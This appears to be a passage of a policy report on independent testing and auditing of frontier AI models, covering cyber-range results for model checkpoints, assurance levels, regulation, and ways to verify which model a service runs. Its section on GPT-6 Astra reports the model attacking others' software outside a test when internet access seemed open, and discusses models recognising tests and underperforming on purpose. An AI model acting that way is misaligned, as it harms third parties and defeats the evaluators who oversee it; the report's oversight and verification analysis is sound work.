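AISI's best-known cyber test is "The Last Ones" (TLO), the 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that Anterola and colleagues use for their threshold. The model starts with access to one part of the network and tries to take over all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the exercise, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a copy of the model saved later in its development, which finished in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

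| Exercise | Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Not completed | 3 of 10 | Not completed |

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The early checkpoint got stuck in the parts of the exercise that involve ordinary computers, so its failure is little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment.

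The newer checkpoint succeeded in six of ten attempts and the older one in three, but ten attempts each are too few to show a real difference. If the two were equally capable, the newer one would still come out at least this far ahead nearly one time in five. The Cooling Tower result makes chance a less likely explanation, and Epoch AI also found the newer version much stronger.

Epoch AI thinks the two checkpoints partly explain the disagreement over whether the alarm about Mythos Preview was exaggerated. Some people who saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were relying on tests of the early checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. But Anthropic gave its Project Glasswing partners the newer checkpoint, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* also reports, so AISI's first results understated the ability of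 the model the partners had.

The shared name can mislead specialists too. Anterola and colleagues credit Mythos Preview with six completions and an average of about 22 steps. If six attempts completed all 32 steps, the other four would have had to stop at step 7 on average for the overall average to be 22. AISI published the 22-step average for the early checkpoint, so the proposal probably combines results from both checkpoints. The proposal also lists two completions for GPT-5.5, while AISI's page lists three. Neither discrepancy changes which models would cross the proposed threshold, because one completion is enough, but a stricter threshold could have separated the two checkpoints.

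AISI notes that a notable jump in ability does not always come with a new model release. A company that rates a model only once, when it first announces the model, could miss such a jump. A test report or rating should therefore identify the checkpoint as well as the product.

### Token budgets and tests that models have outgrown

A model's score also depends on its token budget, the amount of text it may process and write during a task. Mythos Preview was still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt at The Last Ones, so its score is a minimum. Ten attempts at the full budget would cost $10,000 at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, which a criminal group could easily afford.

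AISI sets a much lower limit, 2.5 million tokens per task, for a separate set of narrower cyber tasks. It uses these tasks to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the model completes 80% of the time. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. AISI knows that the limit understates what models can do, but keeps it fixed so that older and newer models can be compared.

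In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The horizon would grow nearly threefold in a year at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI can't yet tell whether they mark a lasting acceleration.

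One reason it can't tell is that the tasks are almost too easy for these models. Only six take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. The newer Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the small budget. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. Without the cap, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon, and the results give only a lower bound on what the models can do.

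A budget of 2.5 million tokens is useful for tracking progress but unsuitable for rating a model, because an attacker has no reason to stop there. A rating should use the largest budget that a plausible attacker could pay for, and the tester should state it. Otherwise a company could keep a model below a threshold by ending each attempt early.

When a test becomes too easy for models, testers have to replace it, and the new scores are hard to compare with old ratings. OpenAI has retired two tests it used to decide whether models reached High in cybersecurity. AISI's existing simulated networks have no active defenders and don't penalize a model for setting off alarms, so Mythos Preview's results don't show how it would do against a well-defended network. AISI is building harder simulations with active defenders.

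### What outsiders could establish about GPT-6 Astra

Most of the outside evidence on Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity came from Irregular, whose *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* groups challenges by how difficult the company expected them to be. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium, 39% of the Hard and none of the Elite. GPT-5.6 Sol had also done better on Hard than on Medium, though by a smaller margin. People's sense of difficulty is evidently an unreliable guide to how difficult a task will be for a model. This is a problem for OpenAI's Critical tier, which depends on whether a target is "hardened".

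In one of Irregular's challenges, Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a common browser and used it to run its own code. Irregular makes clear that it had switched off the browser's sandbox, the barrier that contains such an intrusion, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox. Someone who read only that Astra had "exploited a browser" would probably imagine something more serious.

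AISI's findings in the Astra system card concern the model's behaviour and how easily people could monitor it, so they neither support nor contradict the Critical rating. In one fully simulated test, AISI gave Astra difficult cyber challenges in an environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise, such as trying to slip harmful code into other people's software, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. AISI warns that it tested only a narrow range of bad behaviour.

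The testers also reported limits on their work. Because its time was limited, AISI did not finish its agentic tests of monitoring, in which the model would have used tools on longer tasks. It therefore makes no claim about how well monitoring works on Astra overall. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days, only two of them with high-volume access that showed the model's reasoning. Partly because the testing was so short, Apollo does not regard the low rates of misbehaviour it found as substantial evidence about the model. Models may also recognise a test or underperform on purpose, and OpenAI doubts that it would reliably catch deliberate underperformance.

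These limits have little bearing on the cyber rating, because a model looks less capable than it is when the test is short or the model holds back, and OpenAI has already put Astra in its highest tier for cybersecurity. The limits matter more for OpenAI's findings that Astra fell short of the Critical threshold in biology and the High threshold in AI self-improvement. They also matter for tests of behaviour, where a model that recognises the test may act more safely than it would in real use.

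### What CAISI checked for Fable 5

CAISI's researchers tested Claude Fable 5's original safeguards and the new filter that Anthropic added before restoring access, around the time of the model's suspension in June. They tested the product that customers would use, so their result applies to Fable's label and not to the abilities in the weights it shares with Mythos.

Anthropic reported that the researchers agree both sets of safeguards are "extraordinarily strong", but did not say how long they spent testing, which attacks they tried or what they would have counted as a failure. AISI's interim findings on Fable's launch safeguards were much more informative because they covered how long testers took to find a jailbreak and how far it got them.

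The two verdicts could both be right, because experts can sometimes bypass safeguards within hours even when those safeguards are far stronger than other models'. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which restricted Fable after learning of a way around the original safeguards. A published CAISI report would help outsiders judge whether the department overreacted or its testers were measuring something else.

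CAISI and AISI have also tested Anthropic's safeguards over longer periods. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the institutes examined several versions of the company's filters on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found a range of vulnerabilities before and after release. Repeated testing is better than a single check because a company can fix a weakness and let the same testers attack the new version. In June, Anthropic also promised the US government computing power and staff to help with testing.

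### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want outside testing to become more like financial auditing. Auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. They would examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm before it is released. For example, testing a finished product would not have caught the July break-in at Hugging Face, which began in an internal OpenAI test.

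The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much confidence an audit supports.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the audit can support | When it could apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Limited conclusions about that system | Now; proposed as the baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and more of the company's practices | Conclusions about company-wide risk that depend less on the company's word | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
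| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Greater confidence, with fewer untested assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to detect deliberate concealment | Confidence that the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Depending on the level, an auditor might interview staff and examine the model's internal workings, training records, use of computing power and minutes of safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. The outside tests of Astra seem closest to AAL-1, since they covered one model under conditions that OpenAI set.

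An AAL-2 audit could answer some questions that the Astra system card leaves open. An auditor bound to secrecy could learn which browser and operating system Astra broke into, check how well defended the targets were, and publish only a conclusion. The auditor could also read OpenAI's full internal report on Astra's safeguards, which the public has seen only in summary.

A company determined to cheat could still deceive an auditor at AAL-2, for example by supplying a weaker checkpoint or leaving out an embarrassing record. Only an AAL-4 audit could rule that out. Brundage and colleagues call for research and trial audits to make the two upper levels practical. Until then, a good audit is still useful because it can catch mistakes, exaggeration and some concealment, but it does not provide proof.

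### What the law requires

In the United States, federal testing before release remains voluntary under the framework the White House completed in August, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026).

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models without relying on the provider's voluntary cooperation, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan reported that month. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission request access to a model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to test it. The article does not require regular evaluations, so a model can be on sale for years without an official one.

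An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. It is the first US state law to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

A year between audits is long enough for findings to go out of date. Anthropic changed Fable 5's filters several times in one summer, so a finding about the product in June could have been wrong by July. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit state the conditions under which its findings hold, and that the findings lapse when those conditions change. An annual visit would suit matters that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions. A new model, a serious incident or a major change to the safeguards would trigger an extra review, and automated monitoring would cover smaller changes. The Illinois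 audits would be much more useful with such reviews between them.

### Independence, secrecy and cost

A tester who depends on a company for access or money has a reason to judge it leniently. Irregular's report on Astra thanks OpenAI for its commitment to testing. The thanks may be deserved, but a reader can't easily tell whether Irregular was being polite or protecting its relationship with the company. Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the industry. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies.

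Government testers are not paid by the companies they test, but they may face political pressure. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, was forced out as head of CAISI after four days. White House officials were reportedly worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic, although Burns had given up equity in the company to take the job. CAISI also has no permanent basis in law, so an administration could reshape or close it fairly easily.

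Every tester faces some pressure, but the kind varies. For example, a US administration cannot dismiss the head of AISI, and a company cannot cut CAISI's funding. When two testers under different pressures test the same checkpoint and agree, a reader has good reason to believe the result. Legal powers of access also help, because a company that dislikes a tester's last report can't respond by withholding its next model.

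Secrecy is harder to deal with, because a detailed report could teach criminals how to attack a hospital. Yet *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects to accepting AI systems on institutional faith instead of verifiable evidence, and readers have to take an unexplained verdict on faith. AISI's reports on Mythos Preview are a good compromise. They give the number of attempts, the token budget, the success rate and the main weaknesses of the test, none of which would help an attacker much. Auditors could publish the same details and give the full report to the company's board and, where appropriate, to regulators.

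Cost is the weakest objection to testing for the largest companies, whose revenue far exceeds the price of an audit, but it does limit testers. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip. At an illustrative $2 an hour, that is $400,000, more than many nonprofits could spend on one model. An auditor can avoid repeating all of this work by inspecting the company's records, rerunning a sample of the tests and focusing its own effort on attacks the company didn't try.

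Skilled auditors may be harder to find than funding. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits will turn into box-ticking if the number of auditors grows too quickly, and they propose accreditation to keep standards up. Companies will also object to delays before a release. Testers can shorten these delays by starting on a near-final version, as Apollo did with Astra, but they should then repeat the most important tests on the version that customers receive. If AISI had skipped that step with Mythos Preview, it would have missed the checkpoint that completed both of its simulated attacks.

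## Checking which model is running and what it is used for

An auditor who tests the first version of a model that customers receive can't tell whether they later get the same checkpoint, the same weights with looser filters, or a different, cheaper model. Even if customers still get the tested model, the test doesn't show who is using it or for what.

### Comparing a service's answers with a reference

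Many companies sell access to open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, and an auditor can compare each service with the published weights. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for this that needs only the text a service returns.

The auditor chooses about 25 prompts, such as unfinished passages from Wikipedia, and collects around ten answers to each from the service and ten from the reference weights. Language models choose words partly at random, so even two honest copies give different answers. The auditor therefore takes pairs of answers to the same prompt, counts the positions where their characters match, and calculates

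$$D = m_{RR} + m_{SS} - 2\,m_{RS}$$

Here $m_{RR}$ is the average number of matches between two reference answers, $m_{SS}$ is the average between two answers from the service, and $m_{RS}$ is the average between a reference answer and an answer from the service. Suppose these averages are 60, 70 and 50. Then $D$ is 60 + 70 − 2 × 50 = 30. If the service ran the reference model, the three averages would be about equal and $D$ would be close to zero.

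To check whether $D = 30$ could be due to chance, the auditor randomly splits all the answers into two groups, recalculates $D$ and repeats this many times. If fewer than 1% of the splits give a value of 30 or more, the service probably differs from the reference.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (a particular model from a particular provider) and found that 11 differed from Meta's weights. Each audit cost less than $1. A failed test doesn't prove fraud, since a provider may have compressed the weights to save memory or misconfigured the model. But some endpoints were further from Meta's weights than a different model would have been. The test also usually detected when the researchers had retrained a small Llama model on 1,000 examples, which is useful because retraining can remove refusals.

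A dishonest provider can make this test much less effective. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that the test did no better than chance when a provider used a compressed model for only 20% of requests. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each token gives stronger evidence, but many providers don't reveal them.

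Honest providers also differ in how much randomness they allow and which standing instructions they add. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, accounts for these differences. It measures how unlikely each answer would be from the claimed model, adjusts for any shift that affects all the answers, and counts those that still look unusual. With 200 requests, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two earlier tests, adjusted to tolerate the same honest variation, never detected the main substitutes at that rate. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest endpoints.

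In one setting, *API-TAIL* never detected a 10% substitution by an earlier release of the same model. Such misses matter for classification because two versions of a model may write very similar text and still differ in a dangerous skill, as the checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview differed in hacking.

Outsiders have no reference weights for closed models such as GPT-6 Astra, so *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares a reseller with the developer's official service. The method is to repeatedly ask both to make simple choices, such as picking a number, because models differ in which answers they give most often. An audit takes 250 requests and costs less than five cents. This can expose a dishonest reseller, but if the developer changes its own model, the reference changes too. An auditor could get around this by saving the official service's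 answers on the day of certification and comparing later answers with them.

### Attestation by secure hardware

A developer can identify a model's weights without publishing them by releasing a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the whole file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash. But the developer could publish the hash of one file and run another, so an auditor also needs evidence from the server of which file is running.

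Some processors and AI chips can provide evidence of what software they are running. They isolate and encrypt part of a computer's memory so that the computer's operator can't read or alter what runs there. The chip measures the software loaded into this protected area and signs the measurement with a secret key. Anyone can then check the signature. This process is called attestation.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses attestation to link a test result to the model that customers later use. The developer loads its encrypted weights into the protected area and the auditor loads an encrypted test, so neither sees the other's material. Software in that area hashes both, runs the test and publishes a signed record linking the hashes to the score. When the developer deploys the model, the software compares the model's hash with the one in the record and stops if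 the hashes differ. Customers receive a signed statement linking each answer to the model, the prompt and the audit score.

This prototype ran an eight-billion-parameter model on ordinary processors and cost about 22 times as much as running it on a graphics chip. AI chips with built-in protection have since removed most of that extra cost. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a slowdown of about 1.5% to 3% for a 229-billion-parameter model. Poorly configured software could reduce speed by 30% to 40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai and measured only speed, not whether the protection withstands attack.

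Physical access is a known weakness. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025 in which someone inserts a device between a machine's memory and its socket to extract secrets. It notes that guarded data centres are harder to attack this way. Guarding helps against outsiders, but it doesn't help an auditor who doubts the company that runs the data centre.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing the secret numbers in it or requiring trust in a chip manufacturer. The developer first publishes a fingerprint that commits it to particular weights. For each request, the developer turns the model's calculation into a huge set of equations and produces a short proof that the weights, prompt and answer satisfy them. The customer checks the proof against the fingerprint. If the developer used different weights,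 the proof would almost certainly fail.

Producing a proof takes much more computation than checking one. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, needed almost 15 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. In August 2026, the start-up Attestable reported 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that Attestable described these results as early and released nothing that would let outsiders reproduce them.

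In November, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it handles about 110 tokens per second for the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick on one Nvidia H100. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and is done once per model. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and a customer can check it in 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

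| Method | Parameters | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation, *Attestable Audits* prototype | 8 billion | About 22 times that of a graphics chip |
| Attestation, Nvidia Blackwell | 229 billion | 1.5% to 3% slower |
| Zero-knowledge proof, zkLLM | 13 billion | Almost 15 minutes for 2,048 tokens |
| Zero-knowledge proof, FlashProve | 400 billion, 17 billion active per token | About 72 times the usual chip time |

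Companies can't simply add FlashProve to an existing service. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* explains that FlashProve proves the output of a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while ordinary services use floating-point numbers. Small rounding differences change some of the words. None of 192 replies generated in the ordinary way fully matched the top choices of the whole-number version, so an honest company that kept its usual software would fail an exact check. A looser check would accept more honest replies but prove less. Mint's *What is FlashProve?* reports that Anthropic has not announced plans to use FlashProve in its own products.

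Proving every answer would take 72 times the usual chip time, which is impractical for most services. Xia and colleagues suggest that a provider commit to its calculations as it makes them and prove only a random sample later. Proving one request in a thousand would add about 7% to the chip time. A provider that substituted another model for one request in ten would have about a 0.5% chance of passing 50 random checks. This works only if the provider must commit before it learns which requests the auditor will choose.

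In a faster method, the provider commits to a record of the model's internal values and reveals a few of them for checking. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the commitment took about six milliseconds for a seven-billion-parameter model, while a zkLLM proof took more than six minutes. The method's guarantee is weaker because it assumes that a different model would produce recognisably different values.

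### Why proof of identity is not proof of harmlessness

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos have the same weights, so a hash of the weights can't distinguish them. Even a perfect proof that those weights produced an answer wouldn't tell a customer whether Anthropic's cyber filters were on. The proof or attestation would have to cover the filters too. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes an attestation that links the weights, the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), the input and the output. A developer could add the filter software to such an attestation.

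A proof also does not establish that the weights are good. Xia and colleagues warn that a provider could choose weights that have the size and structure of a large model but behave like a much smaller one, and a proof for that model would still be valid.

An auditor therefore has to supply the evidence about danger separately. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), a different paper from *Attestable Audits*, the server reports the hash of the weights and a certificate links that hash to a test score. This separation is useful because the hash and the score can go out of date at different times. If someone finds a better way to elicit hacking skills, the hash will still match but the score will be too low. An auditor could then withdraw the certificate without questioning the model's identity.

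### Checks on customers and their use

Developers and governments have four main ways to check use:

- **Customer checks** establish who is asking for access and why, as OpenAI does for Daybreak.
- **Retained logs** let the developer review what users asked and what the model answered.
- **Usage reports** are summaries, from the customer or the developer, of who used the model and for what purpose.
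- **End-use inspections** send someone to see the model in use, as export officials visit buyers of controlled equipment.

Resellers undermine all four. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to closed models, including in countries where the developers don't offer it. Individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of them. The developer may have checked the reseller but not its customers, whose requests all appear in the log under one account, so an inspector wouldn't know whom to visit.

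The reseller's customers can't be sure which model they are getting either. In tests of three of these services, 11 of 24 endpoints failed an identity check. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of questions correctly on a medical test through Google's official service, but only about 37% through the resellers.

When an account is stolen, the developer has properly checked its owner but not the thief. The log records the thief's requests under the owner's name, and an inspector who visits the owner finds a legitimate business. The developer's best chance of catching the thief is to notice a change in behaviour, such as a hospital's account suddenly probing a bank's systems, though a careful thief would avoid such an obvious change.

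When a model runs on a classified network, as with Claude inside Maven, the developer can't read the logs, so a usage report contains only what the military chooses to disclose. Government inspectors with the right clearances could check the report, but they answer to the government whose conduct is in question. Independent courts or legislators with access to the records would provide stronger oversight.

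Customer checks and logs don't cover downloaded weights, and an inspector would first have to find the computer running them. Attestation doesn't help, because people who have the weights can run them on ordinary hardware without it.

Logs also have limits as evidence. According to noze, Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't record the content of requests unless the customer turns logging on. Even a full log doesn't show which weights produced the response.

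### What the checks cost in privacy

A log detailed enough to reveal an attack also contains private information about honest users. A hospital's security team might paste network maps, staff names and a list of unrepaired flaws into a prompt. Anyone who stole the log could use it to plan an attack on the hospital. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable and Mythos limited how much a thief could take at once, but an investigator might need older records to recognise an attack that unfolded over several months.

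Secure hardware makes this conflict worse. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes it as a way to use a model without revealing the inputs or outputs to the system's operator. It can therefore prove which model is running while preventing the developer from seeing misuse. As a compromise, the safety filter could run inside the protected area and send out only alerts. Users would have to trust the filter not to flag too much, although outsiders could inspect its code and use attestation to confirm that the server runs that version.

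### A certified defensive variant, six months later

Suppose a regulator certifies a "defensive" variant of a model that finds software flaws. The certificate specifies the hash of the weights and a filter that blocks requests for working exploits. It limits access to the security teams of named hospitals, which may use the variant only to test their own networks. Six months later, an auditor wants to know whether these conditions are still being met.

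| Method | Same weights? | Same filters? | Same user? | Same purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical comparison | Probably, unless the change is small or rare | Only if the test includes requests the filter should block | No evidence | No evidence |
| Attestation | Yes, if the hardware is sound | Yes, if it covers the filter | No evidence | No evidence |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, for the answers proved | Only if the proof covers the filter | No evidence | No evidence |
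| Customer check | No evidence | No evidence | Only at the time of the check | Only what the customer stated |
| Retained logs | No evidence | Some, from blocked requests | The account, not the person | Often, if they record the target |
| Usage report | Only as reported | Only as reported | Only as reported | Only as reported |
| End-use inspection | Only if the inspector can test the server | Only if the inspector can test the server | Yes, on that day | Partly, on that day |

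If the developer has replaced the weights with a newer checkpoint, attestation reveals it at once because the hash no longer matches. But the hash would also change if the developer had only corrected a harmless fault, so the auditor needs to repeat the most important tests before concluding anything about danger. A statistical comparison, by contrast, might miss a new checkpoint that is much better at hacking but writes ordinary text in the same way.

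If the developer has loosened the filter and left the weights alone, a proof that covers only the weights will still pass. The auditor could detect the change with an attestation that also covers the filter, or by sending exploit requests and seeing which get through. A fall in blocked requests in the log would be a reason to look more closely, but it could also mean the hospitals were making fewer risky requests.

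Suppose a thief is using a hospital employee's account. The weights and filters are as certified, so every technical proof passes, and the original customer check was also correct. Only the log is likely to reveal the theft, and only if the thief behaves differently from the employee.

The hardest case is an approved employee of one hospital who uses the variant to look for flaws in a neighbouring hospital's network. The model, filter and user all match the certificate. If the log records the target, someone could detect the misuse by comparing that target with a list of the first hospital's servers.

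The regulator should therefore require attestation of both the weights and the filter, and a log of which account tested which server. This log would hold much less private information than a full record of every conversation, and the developer could keep the full text only for requests that trigger an alert. The employee could still use the model to test a copy of the neighbour's software on an approved server, write an exploit by hand for the flaw the model finds, and launch the attack from a laptop at home.
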